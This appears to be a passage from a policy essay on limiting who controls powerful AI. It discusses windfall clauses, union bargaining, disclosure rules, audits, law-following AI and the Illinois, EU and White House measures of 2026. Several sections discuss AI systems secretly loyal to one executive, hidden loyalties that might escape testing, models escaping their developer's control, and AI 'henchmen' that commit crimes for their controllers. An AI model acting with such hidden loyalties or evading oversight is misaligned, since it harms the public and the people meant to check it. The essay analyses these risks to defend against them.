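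Under the illustrative scale, a company would give away nothing from profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of any profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of those between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that. If the world produces $120 trillion a year, a company with $100 billion in profits would owe nothing. One with $2 trillion would owe about $171 billion, or $21 for each person on Earth. One with $15 trillion would owe about $3.7 trillion, or nearly $450 per person.

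The clause is a contract that courts would have to enforce. A company that earned an eighth of world output might ignore a court, move beyond its reach or get the law changed. The promise would be least reliable when the company owed the most, unless a government outside the company's control could still seize its assets.

No company appears to have signed the clause. OpenAI's old cap on investor returns was similar in spirit, but the company removed it in 2025. The closest current scheme is a fund that Anthropic announced in *Investing in the public benefit* (October 2026). If its stockholders agreed, Anthropic would commit 5 per cent of its shares to the fund, and its board could add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might give money to charities or directly to people harmed by AI.

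Portfolio's *Eljött a pillanat, amikor az AI-laboroknak is fizetniük kell a gazdasági sokkokért?* (2026) calls this a modified windfall clause, because it depends on the share price rather than profits and lets the board decide on later contributions. At Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion, the first 5 per cent was worth $48.25 billion. That would be a very large charitable gift, but if the fund divided all of it among Americans, each would get a single payment of about $142.

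The fund's 5 per cent stake could grow a good deal. Sultan and Shah reported in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that Anthropic had yet to disclose the baseline and the thresholds for increases. If each increase required the company's value to grow by half again, a tenfold rise in value would bring the stake to 15 per cent. If each required growth equal to half of the original baseline, the same rise would bring it to 41 per cent. The board would have to approve every increase.

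Anthropic would also own the fund, so the public would gain no leverage over the company. People the fund helped might hesitate to criticise Anthropic, although the company has promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. Anthropic could bind itself by giving the shares to an independent body with the right to vote them and to sue if the board withheld a promised increase.

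### Bargaining while there is still work

Workers can demand a say over AI while employers still need them. In 2023, about 11,500 American screenwriters went on strike for 148 days. Under the agreement they won, AI cannot count as a writer, so a studio cannot use an AI draft to reduce a writer's pay or credit. A writer may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio cannot require it and must tell writers when material it gives them came from AI. The agreement also set minimum numbers of writers for many television series, so studios still had to hire people for them.

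The Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract with the Hollywood studios ran only until 1 May 2026, so the writers had to bargain again while AI systems were improving. It also bound only the companies that signed it, so a new studio could make films with AI and sell them more cheaply.

Sectoral bargaining addresses this second problem by setting terms for a whole industry. If one of ten call-centre companies agreed to keep its human staff, it might lose customers to the other nine. If all ten had to keep theirs, none would be at a disadvantage to the others, though they could still lose customers to companies abroad. American unions usually bargain with one employer at a time, but California created a council in 2023 that can set wages across large fast-food chains.

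Consultation rights require employers to talk to workers before introducing a new system. In Germany, elected works councils can block software that monitors employees until the two sides agree on terms or an arbitrator decides. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an AI system has also been able to bring in an expert at the employer's expense. Workers therefore learn about automation while they can still strike over it. But consultation may slow useful changes and, like sectoral agreements, can put existing staff ahead of people looking for work.

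American unions have already won limits on surveillance and some protection against displacement, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (November 2026). It calls for Congress to pass bills like the PRO Act, which would make it easier to form unions and stop employers from permanently replacing strikers. The House passed that bill in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate never did. New America's *Working People Need Standing to Shape the AI Economy* (2026) calls for worker and community organisations to have the money and staff to take part wherever key decisions about AI are made. The Roosevelt Institute's *Giving Workers More Power to Bargain Over AI* (2026) also backs labour reforms as a counterweight to the AI industry.

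Past automation suggests that a union can keep its power for a long time if some of its members' work remains essential. In 1960 dockworkers on the American west coast let employers bring in machines in return for guaranteed pay and better pensions. Containers then eliminated most loading of ships by hand. But the remaining dockworkers could still close the ports, and in 2023 they won a 32 per cent pay rise over six years.

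New York's newspaper printers kept their income after losing their bargaining power. In 1974 their union let the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* set type by computer in exchange for lifetime jobs for about 1,800 printers. The newspapers kept paying some of them into the 1990s, long after they had stopped needing typesetters, when a printers' strike would no longer have stopped the papers from coming out. The guarantee survived because courts would enforce the contract and because honouring it cost less each year as printers retired.

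Workers who expect to become unnecessary should probably bargain for something they can keep. In The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?*, Paolo Natali argues that workers who lose their jobs to AI should own part of the capital that replaced them. He doubts that they can form new unions, because their jobs may vanish before they see themselves as a group. Existing unions could demand voting shares instead of higher wages, and an employer might agree while a strike would still be expensive. But unions bargain for people who already have jobs, so the New York agreement did nothing for people who would have become printers later. A young programmer without a job likewise cannot threaten to strike.

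## Policies that limit who controls AI systems

Some policies directly limit who controls AI systems. Sharing ownership may not do this, since a union could win its members shares in an AI company without learning what the company's best system can do or whose orders it follows. Policies on control would make companies and governments reveal what they are doing, have AI systems trained to refuse certain orders, or stop any one group from having the only powerful systems. Nearly all of these policies need a court, a regulator or an elected official to enforce them, so they depend indirectly on the public's leverage.

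### Finding out what companies have built

An executive who planned to use an unreleased system to gain power over a government would want outsiders to underestimate the system. Requiring companies to disclose what their systems can do makes this deception harder, especially if the rule covers systems used only internally. Regulators can fine a company that lies, but only if they discover the lie and have a government willing to back them.

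Companies can also disclose the rules they train their models to follow. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) says the company's models should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks. If Anthropic removed that rule from a later edition, outsiders would notice. But the document covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company trains some specialised models differently. Readers also can't tell from a published rule whether training made the models follow it.

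Outside auditors could check whether an AI system that serves a government or a company is secretly loyal to an individual. 80,000 Hours points out that the same audits could catch systems with aims that nobody intended, so they would be useful even if no executive ever tried to build in a secret loyalty. It also warns that hidden loyalties might escape rigorous testing. A clean result would therefore mean little unless the auditors had shown that they could find such loyalties.

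Auditors may also be lenient with the companies that pay them. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, about half of it for other services, and Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. Two California bills from 2025 proposed rules for outside checks on AI. As introduced, AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and let the public report misconduct. SB 813 would have the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers, who would then get some protection from lawsuits. That protection encourages companies to submit to checks, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. Both bills address the quality of safety checks, and neither directly limits who may control an AI system.

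Whistleblower protection helps when a plot leaves few traces for an auditor to find. In the earlier example of a president who needed only 10 officials to cancel an election, the chance that nobody would talk was about 90 per cent. If legal protection raised each official's chance of talking from 1 to 10 per cent, the chance of silence would fall to 35 per cent. Courts have to enforce the protection, for example by ordering an employer to pay someone it dismissed. The protection has no effect once software has replaced all 10 officials.

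### AI that refuses illegal orders

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that developers design AI agents to obey the law even when their users tell them to break it. They worry about "AI henchmen", systems that would commit crimes when doing so served whoever controlled them. A law-following police system would refuse an order to arrest opposition candidates without legal grounds. This would restore some of the protection lost when software replaces officers who might have refused.

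Governments could require such training for any system they buy, and auditors could test it. After that, the system's refusal wouldn't depend on anyone going on strike or winning an election, which makes this policy unusually promising for a time when the public has little leverage. But the protection lasts only as long as people who want to break the law can't retrain the system on their own.

It is also unclear whose reading of the law the system should follow. Suppose a president orders it to seize ballot boxes, her lawyers say this is legal, and no court has ruled. If the system defers to her lawyers, it gives no protection against her. Waiting for the courts might take months, and she may have appointed the judges. If the system relies on its own reading, the company that trained it has in effect appointed a judge whom nobody can remove.

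A partial solution would be to have the system refuse clearly illegal orders and, where the law is in doubt, take only steps that people could later undo. For example, it could guard the ballot boxes where they are until a court rules. People would still disagree about which orders are clearly illegal, and the policy would slow the police down in real emergencies.

The law can also be unjust. A system that followed Mississippi's constitution in 1892 would have given the literacy test to Black people registering to vote. West Virginia's teachers won their pay rise by striking illegally, and a law-following payroll system might have refused to help them. Training AI to obey the law protects the public from a ruler who has to break the law, but it doesn't help if the ruler can change the law first.

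### Sharing access, markets and computing power

Legislators cannot check a president's plans very well if her advisers have much better AI than they do. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best systems widely where this is safe, and otherwise with several trusted groups, such as Congress and auditors. A committee could then use a system as capable as the president's to examine a defence contract or look for mistakes in an official forecast. Courts could use one to test a government's technical claims. Congress could make this access a condition of funding the government's own AI, and this would work as long as the president still needed Congress for money. Someone would also have to check that the AI company wasn't giving legislators a weaker version.

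Competition policy is meant to keep a government from depending on one supplier. Regulators can block mergers, ban exclusive deals, and make a cloud company serve its rivals on fair terms. If four companies can supply police software, a minister can replace one she no longer trusts. But all four could agree to serve the same ruler. Competition regulators also need to be independent of the people they might offend. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two main American competition authorities.

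80,000 Hours also suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States, so that a group that captured the American government would not automatically control most of the world's AI. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, so the policy would require a large shift. Location may also matter less than ownership. If an American company runs a data centre in Norway, the Norwegian government can cut off the electricity, but the American government can pressure the company and restrict the supply of new chips. The policy relies more on foreign governments than on the American public, so it might keep working after Americans had lost their leverage, but it would help ordinary people only if those governments still answered to their own voters.

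### Powers that expire

A government might take control of AI companies or data centres during a war or a large cyberattack and then keep it. A sunset clause makes an emergency power lapse on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so opponents only have to block its renewal. For example, Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act expanded the government's power to collect business records after the attacks of September 2001. Congress renewed it several times but let it lapse in March 2020.

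A sunset clause is much weaker if the person who holds the power can also renew it. American presidents can renew national emergencies themselves each year, and they have kept the one declared over Iran in 1979 in force for more than four decades. In 2019 both houses of Congress voted to end an emergency at the Mexican border, but President Trump vetoed the resolution.

Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years. By then he had banned every other party, and the parliament he controlled renewed it. A sunset clause works only if the legislature can refuse to renew the power, and if officials or AI systems stop using that power once it lapses.

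### What the laws of 2026 cover

Illinois has gone further than other American states in requiring outside checks. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the bill requiring them passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. The governor signed it in July 2026. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it.

From 2028, companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins notes that the laws in California and New York do not require such audits.

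The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

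The definition would probably not apply if an executive used AI to help a president cancel an election, because no one would have to die and a person would supervise the system throughout. A secretly loyal system in a government office might count as escaping its user's control, but only if it also threatened harm on the scale the definition requires. The act excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", and its definition of a developer covers only nongovernmental organisations.

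Auditors under the act check whether a company has met the act's requirements, including that it follow its own plan. They don't have to look for hidden loyalties unless the plan calls for it. The act's whistleblower rules cover only employees whose job is to deal with serious safety incidents, and only if they report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act to certain officials or managers. Other employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. An engineer who found that the chief executive had secret control of a model might therefore struggle to show that the act protected her.

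The act comes closest to addressing who controls AI by requiring developers to disclose their owners. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5 per cent, but a publicly traded one must list only those who own at least half. If Illinois counts shares rather than votes, Anthropic's founders might not be listed, even though they are guaranteed a majority of the votes.

Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, which are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audit rule covers companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and even the smallest of these takes in more than $1 million a day. Companies may worry more about the embarrassment of a bad audit, since they have to publish the report, with redactions.

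Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws in Illinois, California and New York as sharing a basic template. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 both make developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Voters elect the attorney general in all three states, so enforcement depends on elections and on Congress not overriding state law.

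The European Union has much stronger powers. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, list harm to democratic processes among them. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, and order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of $40 billion could be fined up to $1.2 billion.

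*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) criticises the EU for sorting AI by how people use it, which leaves the concentration of power further upstream comparatively unexamined. This criticism applies less to the EU's rules for general-purpose models, which cover the developers themselves. But the European Commission would have to interpret "systemic risk" broadly to act against a company merely for gaining too much power, and the AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission has the advantage that an American president cannot dismiss its officials. However, their main threat is to shut a company out of the European market, and this would lose its force if Europeans no longer had much money to spend.

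On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement creates no common government-appointed auditor and does not specify a testing method. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

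Nobody can enforce the accord, and AI companies have loosened their own promises before. The accord may still have some legal effect. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) says that voluntary commitments can influence what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A court might one day count the lack of an outside evaluator against a company. But the dangers the accord lists all concern safety, and none of its four layers checks the president.

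| | Status in late 2026 | Who enforces it | Does it address concentrated power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | State attorney general | Hardly, apart from disclosing some owners |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | State attorney general | Mainly safety |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | State attorney general | Mainly safety |
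| EU rules for general-purpose models | Commission can enforce them since August 2026 | European Commission | Possibly, through harm to democratic processes |
| White House Accord | Signed, voluntary | Nobody | Safety only |

These laws could still help protect public leverage by accident. An auditor looking for signs that a model might escape its developer's control could find signs that it obeys one executive. Once companies are used to outside audits, legislators could also require auditors to check for hidden loyalties, which would probably be easier than creating audits from nothing.

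### Restraining companies without strengthening the president

If a government can inspect, delay or ban AI systems, a company will find it harder to seize power. But a president could use the same powers to favour loyal companies or to get the best systems for herself. Companies that can refuse the government may be able to block an abuse of power, but they may also be able to force the government to accept their terms.

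In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop terms that barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. People who worry about presidential power will be glad that a company could refuse, but those who worry about corporate power might ask why a private firm should decide what the armed forces may do, especially if it later refuses for worse reasons. Congress could settle this dispute by passing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that apply to every supplier and to the president.

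The president's powers over AI grew in other ways that year. In June Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary review of the most capable models before release. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected to a confidential process that gave the federal government priority access to frontier systems, and asked the president to publish the framework. Officials may need early access to find a danger in time. But if the terms are secret, the public can't tell whether officials may only test a system or also use it before anyone else.

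In November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its AI cases. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that prosecutors should, if the task force asks, notify it when they want to open an investigation and before they bring charges. This could keep different offices from interfering with each other's work. It would also give the president's appointees early warning of any case against a company he favors.

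The effect of reporting therefore depends on who receives the information and who can act on it. If a company reports its capabilities only to the White House, the president gains an advantage over everyone else. If it also reports them to a bipartisan congressional committee, to the courts when a case requires it, and to the public where that is safe, they can use the information to restrain the president too. 80,000 Hours also recommends designing contracts between AI companies and governments so that no side gains too much influence. For example, a contract could require approval from both a court and the legislature before anyone changes who controls a police AI system.

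This solution slows changes and can block good ones. Suppose that two bodies must approve every such change, and that each independently has a 10 per cent chance of approving a bad one and a 90 per cent chance of approving a good one. Only 1 per cent of bad changes would get through, but 19 per cent of good ones would be blocked, which could be serious during a cyberattack.

The policies discussed so far assume that companies and the government are separate enough to check each other. In early 2025 Elon Musk ran xAI while leading the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's effort to cut the federal government. The AI Now Institute argues that DOGE's real aim was to dismantle public services and centralise power, and warns that Musk's companies could benefit from the government data it had obtained. Even if this hostile reading is only partly right, a rule that balances companies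 against the president does little if they are on the same side. AI Now puts more trust in organised workers and local campaigns, which can oppose both, though they would lose leverage if AI reduced the need for workers.

### Wide access and the risk of misuse

Spreading capable AI more widely would make it harder for a small group to dominate, but could make it easier for someone to build a biological weapon. If each organisation with access to a dangerous model had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of letting a terrorist use it, the yearly risk would be 0.1 per cent with one organisation, about 9.5 per cent with 100, and 63 per cent with 1,000. 80,000 Hours accepts that a single developer might also take more care over safety, because it would have no competitors.

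But reaching that position could itself be dangerous, since companies and countries that feared losing everything might take greater risks. Wider access also helps people defend themselves. For example, a hospital that gets a strong model before criminals do can use it to fix security flaws in its computers.

Developers have tried to get some of this benefit by widening access in stages. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to a small group of partners, including big technology companies and banks, and added another 150 organisations in June 2026. A developer can also run the model on its own computers, so that it can cut off customers who misuse it, and give the public a version that refuses the most dangerous requests. Laws could require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders, which would make misuse harder whichever model a terrorist had used.

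Under staged access, developers have so far mostly decided who counts as trusted. A company could use this role to reward its friends, and banks and technology companies already have a lot of power. An independent body could set the criteria instead and count legislatures, courts and auditors as trusted. In the example, adding ten such offices to the 100 organisations with access would raise the yearly risk only from 9.5 to 10.4 per cent. Most of the misuse risk comes from giving everybody the best models, and checking the powerful requires much less sharing than that.

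### Could those in power remove the limits?

80,000 Hours warns that people in authority who want more power might remove limits that become inconvenient. Leaders also remove limits for ordinary political reasons. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers to share some safety information with the government. He introduced his own voluntary review 17 months later, according to PPC Land.

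An executive order is easy to revoke, while a statute, a foreign regulator or a data centre abroad would be harder to remove. But laws don't always protect the officials who are supposed to check a president. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who look for wrongdoing inside federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. A federal judge ruled eight months later that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate the inspectors.

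Supporters of these limits can reply that a limit can be worth having even if it can be removed. Suppose a group wants to make a police AI system loyal to itself. It has to get past an auditor, a whistleblower and a court that must approve changes, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing the plan in time. The group would have only a 34 per cent chance of keeping the plan secret. That risk would deter some people from trying, and others would need more accomplices, who might talk.

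The reply depends on what happens after the exposure. Publicity makes people more likely to act together, but it does not raise what those in power would lose if people did. The inspectors general lost their jobs even though everybody knew about their dismissal. A newspaper might reveal that a country's police system obeyed only the president. The news could bring her down while 20,000 officers were still able to work without the system, but once the last of them had retired, she might not even deny it.
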